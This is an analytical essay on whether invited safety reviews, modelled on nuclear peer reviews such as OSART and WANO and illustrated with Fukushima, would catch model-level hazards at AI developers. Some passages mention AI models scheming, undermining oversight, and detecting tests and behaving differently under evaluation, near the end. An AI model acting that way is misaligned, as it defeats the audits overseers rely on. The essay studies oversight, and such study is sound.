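# Would invited safety reviews of AI developers miss hazards in the models themselves?

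## What do invited safety reviews examine, and what is a model-level hazard?

An invited safety review is an outside examination of an organisation's safety, requested by the organisation or its government. Nuclear power plants have hosted such reviews since the 1980s. The companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to do something similar by letting outsiders test their models, read their risk assessments and, in some cases, certify how they manage their AI work. The hazards a review can catch depend first on what the reviewers examine.

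Reviewers can do a process audit, which checks whether the host, meaning the organisation under review, has sound procedures, clear roles and proper records, and whether its staff do what the documents say. Or they can measure how dangerous the hazard itself is. They can reach very different conclusions depending on which they do, as an invented case shows.

Suppose an AI developer worries that its next model could break into computer networks. Its written policy requires staff to test every new model on 100 hacking tasks before release, and a model that solves 20 or more needs strong safeguards. The staff follow the policy exactly. The model solves 12 tasks, the safety committee checks the figures and approves the result, and the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. But the procedure allows the model only one attempt per task and no tools for running code. With ten attempts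 and a command line, the same model would have solved 60.

A process auditor who visits this company will find a written procedure, trained staff, complete records and a signature from the right committee. Those findings are all correct, but the model still has the wrong safeguards because the company's capability assumption, its belief about what the model can and cannot do, is mistaken. That belief rested on poor elicitation, meaning that the company's tests did not get the model to show its full ability. The company missed a model-level hazard, a danger that lies in what an AI model can do or tends to do, whatever the quality of the developer's procedures. An outsider who tested the model directly from a command line might have found it in a day.

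The two kinds of review overlap. If the audit criteria had required the developer to show that its test drew out the model's full ability, and if the auditor had known enough about models to judge the evidence, the auditor would have noticed the single attempt and the missing tools. Conversely, an outsider who tests only the model learns nothing about whether a thief could copy it from the company's servers.

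### How a nuclear peer review runs

Two organisations run the best-known international programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, sends out Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs). The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a membership body of the companies that run nuclear plants. Both conduct peer reviews, which here means reviews by practitioners from other organisations in the same industry.

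Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), a plant's operator requests an OSART mission through its national regulator or another government body 18 to 24 months ahead. The team leader spends three days at the plant, 12 to 18 months before the mission, to agree the scope with its managers and train its staff in the reviewers' methods. The plant assesses itself against the same standards the team will use and sends the team an information package at least a month before the visit. The plant can declare weaknesses in that package, and if the team agrees with the diagnosis and the remedy, the report lists them as "self-identified issues".

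IAEA staff lead the team. The reviewers come from operating companies and technical support organisations. They should have at least ten years of experience in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory or managerial post in the area they review. Nobody from the host country may serve on the team.

The mission lasts about two and a half weeks. It covers ten core areas (including leadership, training, maintenance, chemistry and accident management) and up to four others that depend on the plant's stage of life. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work, and the guidelines give priority to observation. Every afternoon, each reviewer tries to agree on the day's facts with a counterpart from the plant. Another plant employee may attend the team's daily meeting to point out where its information is incomplete or wrong. Each finding states the problem in one sentence, the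 facts behind it, the possible consequence for safety, and the standard the plant falls short of. That standard must come from the IAEA's safety standards or some publications of the International Labour Office. The finding becomes a recommendation or a suggestion, depending on its significance.

OSART reviewers compare what a plant reports about itself with what they see on site. The IAEA's *OSART report on Torness nuclear power plant, 2018* (2018) makes 4 recommendations and 15 suggestions for the Scottish plant, and several of the facts behind them could not have come from reading procedures alone. The plant had 56 oil leaks against a target of 30, while its own performance indicator for leaks showed green. Faulty equipment was causing 32 alarms in the central control room, and the indicator for those alarms was also green.

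Between 12 and 18 months later, a smaller team returns for four or five days and grades each issue as resolved, progressing satisfactorily or progressing insufficiently. If too many issues are progressing insufficiently (the guidelines give the example of more than half when there are ten or more issues), the IAEA recommends that the country invite another visit a year later.

WANO's reviews follow much the same course. According to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), the programme dates from 1991 and built on the experience of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own review body. The paper describes a review that begins at the host plant's request and treats the station manager as the customer. The word "invited" fits a little less well today, because WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline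 for new reactors from one of its industry working groups, lists hosting and supporting peer reviews among the obligations of membership. Reviewers measure a new unit against WANO's own Performance Objectives and Criteria, using documents, interviews and field observation, and watch the operating crew in a simulator. They call a significant gap an "area for improvement". For plants already in operation, WANO says an independent team from outside the member's organisation does the review and reports on strengths and areas for improvement. Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO has moved towards a review every four years, with a follow-up after two.

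The programmes differ most in who gets to read the result. An OSART report goes first to the government, the plant and the regulator, and the latter two can comment on the draft. The IAEA lifts the restriction on access to the report after 90 days unless the country asks it not to. Many hosts also post the report on their own websites, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* WANO keeps its results on a members-only website. The host of a pre-startup review can share the findings with its regulator, within the limits of its membership obligations, but the public does not see them.

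Wahlström and his co-authors argued for this secrecy on the grounds that people at a plant talk more freely when what they say will stay confidential, whereas the prospect of publication often makes for "a quite diplomatic report" from the IAEA. This trade-off is plausible, but their paper is weak evidence that WANO's reports are actually franker, because it is more than twenty years old and draws on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff.

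### What the nuclear reviewers leave out

According to the preface to the Torness report, each review "starts with the expectation that the plant meets the safety requirements of the ...". The team does not evaluate the plant's overall safety or rank it against other plants. Its conclusions apply to the time of the review, and the operator decides whether to act on them. Under the 2022 guidelines, a mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit against national rules, and it does not cover security except where security and safety measures might interfere with each other. In a notice about a follow-up mission to the Dutch plant at Borssele, the IAEA (2025) likewise described an OSART mission as neither a regulatory inspection nor a design review.

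The exclusion of design matters most here. Every nuclear plant has a design basis, the set of events and their assumed severity that its builders meant it to withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength or a flood of a certain height. A team that does not review the design has no mandate to ask whether a flood could be higher than assumed. The IAEA's *Types of OSART missions* describes missions to operating plants as focused on "the performance of management processes and plant personnel".

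The Torness report gives an example. In 2017 the brake on the hoist of the plant's fuelling machine no longer met the requirements of the safety case, which is the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The plant had found the fault itself, and the reviewers cited it as a sign that managers were slow to deal with known problems. The reviewers used the safety case as their standard, and their finding did not address whether the requirements in it were right.

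An OSART mission can include some hazard analysis. One of its optional areas covers probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates how likely various chains of failure are, though the heading limits this area to how the plant uses such calculations to improve its operations. WANO's exclusions are harder to determine because it publishes less. For new units, its 2025 guideline lists areas that include engineering, equipment performance and emergency preparedness. It has no separate heading for the severity of the events that the plant must survive, although an engineering reviewer might conceivably examine it.

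A review depends as much on the reviewers' knowledge as on its criteria. Wahlström and his co-authors observed that peer reviewers mostly work without an explicit model of what makes a plant safe. Instead, reviewers rely on their own tacit models, and incidents at their home plants shape what they look for. Wahlström's group considered this both a strength and a weakness. It focuses the review on problems that have actually occurred, but it also limits the search to problems that someone on the team has already encountered. Several accidents have since tested that limitation.

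### Three levels at which to audit an AI developer

For AI companies, the split between process and model needs a third category, because many safeguards fall between the two. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the field into three levels. They were writing about auditors who report to the company's own board, but the division also works for outside reviewers.

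A model-level audit checks whether the model's behaviour and hidden abilities match the developer's claims, including whether the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities "reflect real behavior". A system-level audit examines the technical and organisational safeguards around the model: access controls, security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), monitoring of customer use, and incident response. A governance-level audit checks who makes decisions, who can object, and whether the company follows its own safety policy.

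In the invented case, a governance-level auditor would look at the committee and its signature. A system-level auditor would ask whether the company would notice a customer using the model to break into a bank. Only the model-level auditor would ask whether 12 was the right number.

Gomez and colleagues say that each level of audit has a gap which the others must fill. Model-level audits do nothing to prevent theft of the weights, and their findings become outdated quickly as people discover new ways to get round a model's refusals. System-level audits can show that the company would detect such an attack, but not how often attacks succeed, and they cannot establish whether releasing the model was sensible given its capabilities. Governance-level audits can become completely disconnected from technical reality. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk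 registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers used them.

They also describe governance-level audits as the cheapest, the least disruptive to new model releases and the longest to stay valid. Model-level audits need scarce specialists and can delay a release. A company that wants a respectable outside review at a reasonable price will therefore tend to choose the kind that examines the model least, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

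### The outside reviews that AI developers undergo

The table sorts six forms of outside review, each in use or under discussion, by what they examine. A process audit, in the sense used above, covers the governance level and much of the system level.

| Form of review | What the reviewer examines | Process, model or both |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certification | Policies, roles, records and routines | Process |
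| Review of a written risk report | The developer's argument about its models and safeguards | Both, through the developer's account |
| Outside testing of a model | What the model does in tests | Model |
| High-access assessment | Unreleased models, internal data and staff | Both |
| Embedded evaluator | Whatever the developer opens up, over a longer period | Both, if the terms allow it |
| Cross-testing between developers | Another company's models | Model |

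Certification is the most familiar of these from other industries. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to govern its AI work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports on its transparency pages that it has achieved the standard, and says that such certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Because the certificate covers the framework, the company in the invented case could properly hold one on the day it released its model with the wrong safeguards.

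Outside testers, by contrast, examine the model directly. Anthropic says that it has worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, and with METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues add two specialist testers that developers have engaged, Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own), and Irregular, which measures skill at cyberattack. Because these testers work with the model itself, they have the best chance of finding the 60 solved tasks behind the 12, provided that they are better at elicitation than the developer was. They may see little beyond the model, however. Anthropic's external evaluators reach its models through an API, a remote connection for sending requests and receiving answers.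 API access alone doesn't show them how the company weighs their results when it decides on a release.

A review of a risk report falls somewhere in between. Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months, covering threats, safeguards and an overall judgement of the risk, and it says independent outside parties review them. In 2025 METR reviewed one such report, on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. A reviewer in that position can say whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts. Given a result of "12 out of 100", a good reviewer would ask how many attempts the model had, but would have to take the answer largely on trust.

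A high-access assessment is meant to reduce that dependence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to examine a model's internals and training, review the company's allocation of computing power and its governance records, and interview staff. They want auditors to review the whole company because they think accurate tests of isolated parts can still give a wrong picture of the risk. They write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

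An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the developer over a period, with continuing access. This helps the reviewer keep up with changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a team that returned a year after its first visit would find three newer models. But an embedded evaluator who only sits in on policy meetings is still doing a process audit, unlike one who can run experiments on unreleased models.

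In cross-testing, developers examine each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested for flattery of the user, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine human oversight, among other things. OpenAI's tests included resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), invented facts, and scheming. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could see more of the underlying model. These were model-level tests, and neither company reviewed how the other ran its safety tests, who could stop a release, or how well it guarded its weights.

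For that reason the exchange was not a peer review in the nuclear sense, and neither are any of the other five forms. In a true equivalent, safety staff from several developers would spend two or three weeks at another developer, watch its people run their tests, question them, compare what they saw with criteria agreed by the whole industry, and come back later to see what had changed. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that any kind of assurance covered developers' company-wide governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Companies may still have a private arrangement, since a review on WANO's terms would produce no public report.

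## What did nuclear peer reviews miss, and why?

WANO keeps its reports confidential, which makes the failures of peer review hard to study. To show that a review missed a hazard, one has to know that a team visited the plant, what it examined and what it concluded, and outsiders rarely know all three. The table sorts five cases by cause and lists the earlier outside reviews on record.

| Cause | Case | Earlier outside review on record |
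|---|---|---|
| Wrong design assumption | Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011 | IAEA review of the national regulator, 2007 |
| Wrong design assumption | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan, 2007 | WANO review, 1999; OSART mission, 2004 |
| Hazard the industry had underestimated | Barsebäck, Sweden, 1992 | Not established |
| Information withheld by the host | A Japanese operator's inspection records, 2002 | WANO review of one of its plants, 1999 |
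| Facility outside the programmes | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | Not established |

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is the only case where the record shows peer reviewers at the plant before a hazard exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand. The other cases show kinds of hazard that a review could miss, which is weaker evidence than reviewers having looked and found nothing.

### A wrong design assumption: Fukushima Daiichi

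The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. It based this figure on the water level that the 1960 Chilean earthquake caused at a nearby port. Designers of the period normally worked from historical records, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) reports that TEPCO put the seawater intake buildings 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres.

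TEPCO raised its tsunami height estimate as methods improved, to 3.5 metres in 1994, 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The 2002 figure came from a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. TEPCO responded with modest changes, such as raising pumps by 20 centimetres. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not review the new analysis or update the plant's licensing documents. A senior NISA official told the Carnegie Endowment that the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed any numerical study of how far a tsunami would climb the slope at the plant.

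Behind these estimates lay a belief that the site was not prone to large tsunamis. The Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another, had produced great earthquakes further north, but there was no record of one off Fukushima. TEPCO departed from that assumption in two trial calculations:

- The first used a model of the tsunami of the year 869, which had struck the coast around Sendai. It gave a wave of about 9 metres.
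- The second followed a government research body, which had proposed in 2002 that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO borrowed its model of the source from an 1896 earthquake more than 100 kilometres to the north. The result was 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the water intake, and 15.7 metres once the water had run up the slope.

The Carnegie Endowment dates this work to 2008 and treats the two results as one study.

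TEPCO's tsunami specialists doubted the figures. They drilled about 50 boreholes at five places along the coast and found traces of an old tsunami only at the two northernmost. TEPCO asked the Society of Civil Engineers whether the standard method needed revision, and it left the plant unchanged while it waited. The Society was still working on its answer in March 2011. According to the IAEA, the engineers and managers who handled the calculations had no training in nuclear systems and did not understand that a flood could cut off all power and damage the reactor core. They also did not tell the departments responsible for plant safety that the water might rise well above the site.

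According to the Carnegie Endowment, TEPCO gave NISA the results on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami an estimated 13.1 metres high reached the plant and flooded many areas to 14 or 15 metres above sea level. Eleven of the twelve emergency diesel generators in service failed, and fuel in three reactors melted. That June, an IAEA team concluded that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say*, 2011).

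Several earlier reviews had looked at related matters without testing the assumption. In 2007 an IAEA mission examined Japan's system of nuclear regulation. The IAEA still held in 2015 that Japan had had the organisations and systems it needed to meet international standards, though with weaknesses in how they worked. It cited the 2007 mission and the reviews that countries conduct of each other under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The 2007 team did say that NISA's role needed clarifying in relation to a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, but a team that reviews a regulator has little reason to recalculate the wave height at one plant.

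In February 2011 NISA allowed the plant's first reactor to run for another ten years. Its technical review dealt mainly with ageing equipment and did not reassess the tsunami risk. TEPCO's periodic safety reviews also focused on ageing, and its calculations of accident probability covered only failures that began inside the plant. The low calculated risk was part of the company's reason for not improving its older reactors.

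Wahlström and colleagues wrote in 2003 that every operating nuclear plant was expected to have hosted a WANO peer review by 2005. A WANO team may therefore have visited Fukushima Daiichi, but its report would be confidential, so outsiders cannot conclude that reviewers examined the tsunami defences and approved them. The accident illustrates a type of hazard, but it does not show that a peer review failed to catch it.

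Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant and the world's largest by output, has a clearer history. WANO reviewed it in 1999, according to TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所 ＷＡＮＯピアレビューの概要* (2012), a summary of the plant's WANO reviews. An OSART team followed in November 2004. The preamble to the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team* on that visit describes recommendations on operational safety and good practices for other plants to consider. In July 2007 an earthquake shook the plant harder than its design had assumed possible. The Japan Times (2007) observed that this cast doubt on design guidelines revised only ten months before. The news agency Trend reported that the IAEA confirmed the shaking "very significantly exceeded" the design level, but found no significant damage to the parts that mattered for nuclear safety.

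### A hazard the industry had underestimated: Barsebäck

After a pipe break, a reactor's emergency pumps draw water from inside the building and recirculate it to cool the core. Strainers keep debris out of the pumps. At the Swedish plant of Barsebäck in 1992, loosened insulation clogged those strainers far sooner than the industry had assumed. A reviewer who visited before the incident could have missed the danger even after confirming that the strainers were clean, that the staff maintained them on schedule and that they matched the design.

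It is unclear whether any reviewer did so. Wahlström and colleagues mention two published reviews of Sweden's major nuclear utilities, both led by senior officials, but these came after the incident. A small international team later reviewed one of the utilities and kept its report confidential. Barsebäck therefore illustrates a type of hazard but cannot be counted as a failure of peer review.

The industry did learn to look for this hazard once it had seen a case. The IAEA says NISA asked Japanese operators to act on the risk that insulation debris could block the recirculation of cooling water. This was the only example NISA could give of asking operators to act because of operating experience. A peer reviewer who has heard of clogged strainers will ask about them at the next plant, but too late to help the plant where the problem first occurred.

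### Falsified records and an unreviewed facility

TEPCO's falsification of inspection records became public in 2002. WANO peer reviewers had visited at least one of the company's plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in 1999, but that doesn't show that they handled any of the false records.

Even so, the case shows that peer reviews depend on openness and honesty. Wahlström and colleagues write that without them "the whole exercise is likely to be misdirected". When the plant has assessed itself beforehand, they consider judging the honesty of that assessment an important task for the team. Reviewers can compare a document with the equipment it describes, as the OSART team at Torness did with the oil leaks, but it is much harder to check the record of an inspection done years ago on a component they cannot reach.

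TEPCO's tsunami calculations are a better-documented example. An IAEA expert mission visited Japan from 25 May to 2 June 2011, when the accident had made tsunami height the most important question about the plant. TEPCO told the team that a 5.7-metre wave would not run up significantly higher than that. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the company did not report its 2008 study, which suggested that a 9-metre wave could climb above 15 metres, and the study became known only after the mission. The team did not get the most relevant document, even though it was examining the right subject, had the right expertise and had good reason to ask.

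Regulators have legal powers that invited reviewers lack, but in Japan those powers were limited too. The law fixed the type and frequency of NISA's inspections and allowed inspectors in only during specific periods. The government made inspections more flexible in January 2009, after operators' falsified records came to light in 2002 and again in 2006.

The Tokaimura accident of 1999 is a different case, because these programmes had no reason to send reviewers there. JCO, the company involved, processed nuclear fuel and did not run a power plant, so even good reviews would not have covered it. The accident was an unintended nuclear chain reaction, and it led Japan to create a new regulatory framework in 2001.

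### How an accepted assumption escapes review

In a WANO peer review, as Wahlström and colleagues describe it, the team looks for deviations from what is standard at the host plant or within the industry. The reviewers also bring an "implicit norm" from doing similar work at home, so they are quick to notice an untidy control room or a skipped step in a procedure. But if a reviewer's home plant and the host both assume that strainers will stay clear for long enough, the reviewer sees no deviation and has nothing to report. The result is a shared blind spot, a hazard that several reviewers fail to see because they have the same training, methods or assumptions.

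The way a team agrees on its findings makes unfamiliar worries even harder to raise. WANO reviewers ask "so what" of each observation and must then agree on its importance, which is a sensible way to filter out trivia. But Wahlström and colleagues concede that it can be very hard to prove that an observation points to a safety threat, and they want written observations to state facts, not opinions. A reviewer who felt uneasy about a wave that nobody had seen at the site would have struggled to meet that standard. Wahlström and colleagues also say that plant staff might one day absorb the usual questions so thoroughly that reviews produce very few observations. Having so few could mean that the plants had become safer or only that staff had learned what reviewers ask.

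The IAEA found a similar pattern across Japan. In its analysis, the country's operators, regulators and ministries had come to share a "basic assumption" that the robust technical design of their plants would protect them, and they reinforced this belief in one another. People tend to select information that doesn't challenge such an assumption. NISA, for example, rejected proposals to change emergency planning partly because it had already told citizens that a major accident would not happen.

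Fukushima fits this explanation only partly, because not all of the world's nuclear industry shared the assumption. The IAEA's first guide to flood hazards at coastal plants, from 1983, already called for computer modelling of tsunamis, whereas Japan had no official method for assessing tsunami safety until 2002. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Japanese practice lagged behind international standards in its use of historical evidence, its modelling and its regulatory oversight. Even the neighbouring plants used very different figures, according to IAEA data. The heights below are in metres above local reference levels.

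| Plant | Tsunami height assumed before March 2011 | Tsunami height in March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 | 13.1 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Onagawa is only 120 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi. A reviewer comparing the two figures would surely have asked about the gap, and TEPCO would have had a reasonable answer. Onagawa's V-shaped coast was expected to amplify waves, while Fukushima's coast is straight, and most of the great earthquakes on record had struck further north. The IAEA gives the same explanation, but the tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, call the differences between nearby plants "unexplainably" large. Probably only a tsunami specialist would have seen that TEPCO's answer relied too heavily on a short historical record.

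A modest change in assumptions helped protect the Tokai Daini nuclear plant. In 2007 the local prefecture revised its tsunami model, and the plant's operator decided to build a higher wall around its seawater pumps. When the tsunami came, workers had not finished sealing the openings for pipes, so water entered one pump pit and disabled a pump that cooled one of the three emergency diesel generators. The other pit stayed dry, and the pumps for the other two generators survived. The Carnegie Endowment judges that without this work the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators.

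So at Fukushima, leaving design out of the reviews probably mattered more than a norm that all reviewers accepted. An outside tsunami specialist who compared the plant with the best international practice might well have objected, whereas the same comparison at Barsebäck would have given no cause for concern.

### Were the reviewers at fault?

Defenders of the programmes can reply that peer reviews were never meant to check design, and the IAEA's documents support this. The foreword to the IAEA's *OSART（運転安全調査団）評価報告書* (2015), the Japanese translation of a report on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, takes good design, manufacture and construction as given, so a favourable review does not certify them. The IAEA sent experts to study the effects of the 2007 earthquake there under a separate programme of engineering safety reviews, as the title page of the mission report by the IAEA (2008) shows.

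Reviews can also have serious consequences within their remit. Wahlström and colleagues cite a 1995 review of all nuclear plants of Ontario Hydro in Canada, which led to a decision to shut several for extended periods.

This is a good defence of the reviewers, but it does little to help people who rely on their report. If the visiting team takes the design as given, somebody else has to check it, and NISA did not check TEPCO's tsunami studies. A favourable review could then reassure people that the design was safe, even though the reviewers had not assessed it.

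The defence also leaves out evidence that fell within the reviewers' remit. The IAEA points out that OSART missions review how a plant uses operating experience, and other plants had experience of flooding. In December 1999 a storm surge flooded parts of two reactors at Le Blayais in France. The operator then reassessed the flood hazard at all 19 of its sites, raised dykes and installed watertight doors. In December 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. Its operator then built a protective wall and installed a diesel generator on higher ground. International summaries of operating experience covered both events.

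TEPCO examined both and changed nothing at its plants. It dismissed Madras because the event had caused no significant harm and ranked at level 0, the lowest, on the international scale of nuclear events. In 1991, a pipe break at Fukushima Daiichi itself had let seawater into a room of electrical equipment, and TEPCO had not acted on that either. It did make extensive changes at all its plants after the earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and several of those changes helped the emergency response in 2011.

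A peer reviewer could have asked what the plant had changed after the flood at Le Blayais without knowing any wave physics. The answer would have been "nothing", which would have been an ordinary finding about operating experience. That finding might not have led to a new sea wall, but it could have drawn attention to generators and batteries that water could reach.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for the critics. The IAEA warns that people who know an event's outcome tend to see it as more predictable than it was. The Carnegie Endowment says that proper practice "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster, and that it chose "might" over "would" because hazards are so hard to predict. In January 2011 Japan's earthquake research body repeated a forecast that gave a 99 per cent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within thirty years off Miyagi, the region north of Fukushima. The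 actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0. TEPCO had also followed the accepted Japanese method for estimating tsunamis, and its boreholes had given mixed results.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu are more critical. They note that a 1974 catalogue already listed the tsunami of 869 as especially strong near Sendai and referred to 19 earlier studies of it. In their view, TEPCO's analysis appears to contain mistakes that almost nobody experienced in tsunami engineering would have made.

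One way to correct for hindsight is to ignore the 2011 wave and consider only what TEPCO had in its files beforehand. Those files included a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at a site 10 metres above sea level. The calculation might have been wrong, but TEPCO could have asked what would happen to the generators if it were right, without first accepting the result. The IAEA accepts that confirming such a result can take months or years, but says an operator should judge at once whether new information is credible and dangerous, and if so take interim precautions while the experts continue. By that standard, the criticism of TEPCO still holds. It applies to outside reviewers only if they could have seen the calculation and understood it.

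Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that the accident was preventable if, among other things, "there had been international reviews". Given the mistakes they describe, they presumably mean reviews by people able to follow a tsunami calculation, which would not contradict the case against peer reviews. They ask for formal standards for judging how vulnerable nuclear plants are to tsunamis, and for specific training for the engineers who do the calculations and the regulators who check them. An ordinary OSART mission would not have provided those standards or that training.

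### What WANO changed after 2011

WANO's move to a four-year cycle has made its visits much more frequent. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa hosted its first three reviews in 1999, 2010 and 2012. By June 2026 it had hosted eight, according to TEPCO's *ＷＡＮＯピアレビューについて* (2026). More frequent visits help reviewers notice when standards slip and check whether a plant has kept its promises, but they do much less to expose an assumption that every team shares.

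WANO also conducts corporate peer reviews, which examine how decisions at a company's headquarters affect nuclear safety. These address a weakness that Fukushima exposed, since specialists had not explained the tsunami results to the people responsible for reactor safety. A corporate reviewer could at least ask who is told about a worrying calculation and how quickly. WANO is also working with the IAEA and the American and Japanese industry bodies to decide which other reviews can count as equivalent to its own. That would spare plants some duplicated effort, but it could mean fewer independent reviews of each plant.

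The basis of comparison appears to have changed less. WANO first reviewed a Japanese plant after the disaster in 2012, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Fifteen people from nuclear operators in five countries looked at ten areas, including organisation, operations and maintenance, and checked such things as how staff communicated and whether they followed procedures. TEPCO was building tsunami defences at the plant at the time, and describes that work separately from the review. In its 2026 account, TEPCO still describes a WANO review as a comparison with worldwide industry standards, and lists workplace safety among the subjects of the latest visit.

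The IAEA broadened the subjects its missions review. According to the IAEA's summary, its 2015 OSART mission to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa covered severe accident management, which was not among the eight areas that Wahlström and colleagues listed in 2003. Reviewers of this area ask what the staff would do if events went beyond the design basis. This is an improvement because it prepares a plant for errors in the design assumptions, even if nobody on the team can say which assumptions are wrong.

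WANO still keeps its peer review reports confidential. In 2016 Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), asked to read the reports on Japanese plants as part of its inspections. The two organisations negotiated over a memorandum until February 2019, when WANO's governing board decided it could not accept the request for the time being, according to an NRA chronology.

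## Does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI developers?

A review of an AI developer is likely to repeat the nuclear failures only where their causes are also present. The table compares the two settings.

| Feature | Nuclear plant | AI developer | Reviewing AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a review | The operator or its government | Usually the developer | Similar |
| Who knows most about the hazard | The operator | The developer | Similar |
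| Pool of experts | Small | Small | Similar |
| What sets the level of safeguards | Assumed severity of floods and earthquakes | Assumed ability of the model | Similar |
| Practice to compare against | Decades of agreed standards | Few standards, none settled | Harder |
| Pace of change | Same basic design for decades | New models within months | Harder |
| Theory of the hazard | Established physics, short records | Poor understanding of behaviour | Harder |
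| Effect of examination on the hazard | None | Model may act differently under test | Harder |
| Direct test of the hazard | Impossible for a tsunami | Reviewers can run the model | Easier |

### What carries over

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to let reviewers in. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six governance arrangements against criteria from political theory, and gives the UK AI Security Institute the lowest possible mark for its power to correct a developer. The institute tests a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it can't block a release it considers unsafe. Rost did the scoring alone and offers the results as hypotheses, but the institute's lack of legal power doesn't depend on the scoring. Nuclear reviewers can't compel a plant to change anything either, but there is usually a regulator with the legal power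 to do so.

The developer also knows far more than visiting reviewers do, because it trained the model and holds the test records. Brundage and colleagues add that developers might use some dangerous systems only internally, where people testing the public products would not find them. In the same paper, they count the shortage of qualified auditors among the field's most urgent problems and call for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms. In a small community where people move between the two, auditors and developers are likely to miss the same hazards.

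The comparison is closest in how developers choose their safeguards. Several have policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or further review. A developer that believes its model is below the threshold will use weaker safeguards, much as a nuclear plant operator that expects a smaller tsunami builds a lower wall. According to Rost, METR found that these policies vary substantially and share no common threshold for a dangerous capability. A reviewer who had visited several AI developers could ask why their thresholds differ but would need specialist knowledge to judge the answer, as with the tsunami heights at Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi.

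### What makes AI harder to review

Every OSART finding has to name the standard that the plant falls short of. A reviewer at an AI developer would often have no standard to cite. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the industry's tests for dangerous capabilities as voluntary and without standardised coordination. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) traces the science of such tests back to a paper from January 2024. By contrast, Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, count keeping risk "as low as reasonably achievable" among nuclear engineering's well-established approaches.

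The lack of standards has a small advantage. AI reviewers have less accepted practice to trust, so they are less likely to repeat its errors, as reviewers could have done at Barsebäck. But they also can't compare developers against best practice, which might have helped at Fukushima.

Safety reviews can also go out of date faster for AI models than for nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that engineers in fields such as nuclear power validate a system against fixed requirements, after which the safety argument largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. But nobody specifies all of an AI model's abilities in advance, and people keep discovering new ones after release, so a review can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. Frequent new models give a developer more chances to correct a mistaken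 assumption about capabilities, but that won't help if it uses the same weak test each time.

AI hazards are also harder to predict. By 2008, tsunami physics was good enough for one of TEPCO's trial calculations to come close to the 2011 flood. Reviewers have no comparable theory of when a model will deceive its users or work against its developer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests that human misuse may be easier to evaluate than the risk of a model acting autonomously on the wrong aims, which may prove intractable.

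Rost cites research in which recent models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Nuclear reviewers face a mild form of this problem when plant staff learn what visitors usually ask and rehearse their answers, but neither the rehearsal nor the review changes a physical hazard such as a flood.

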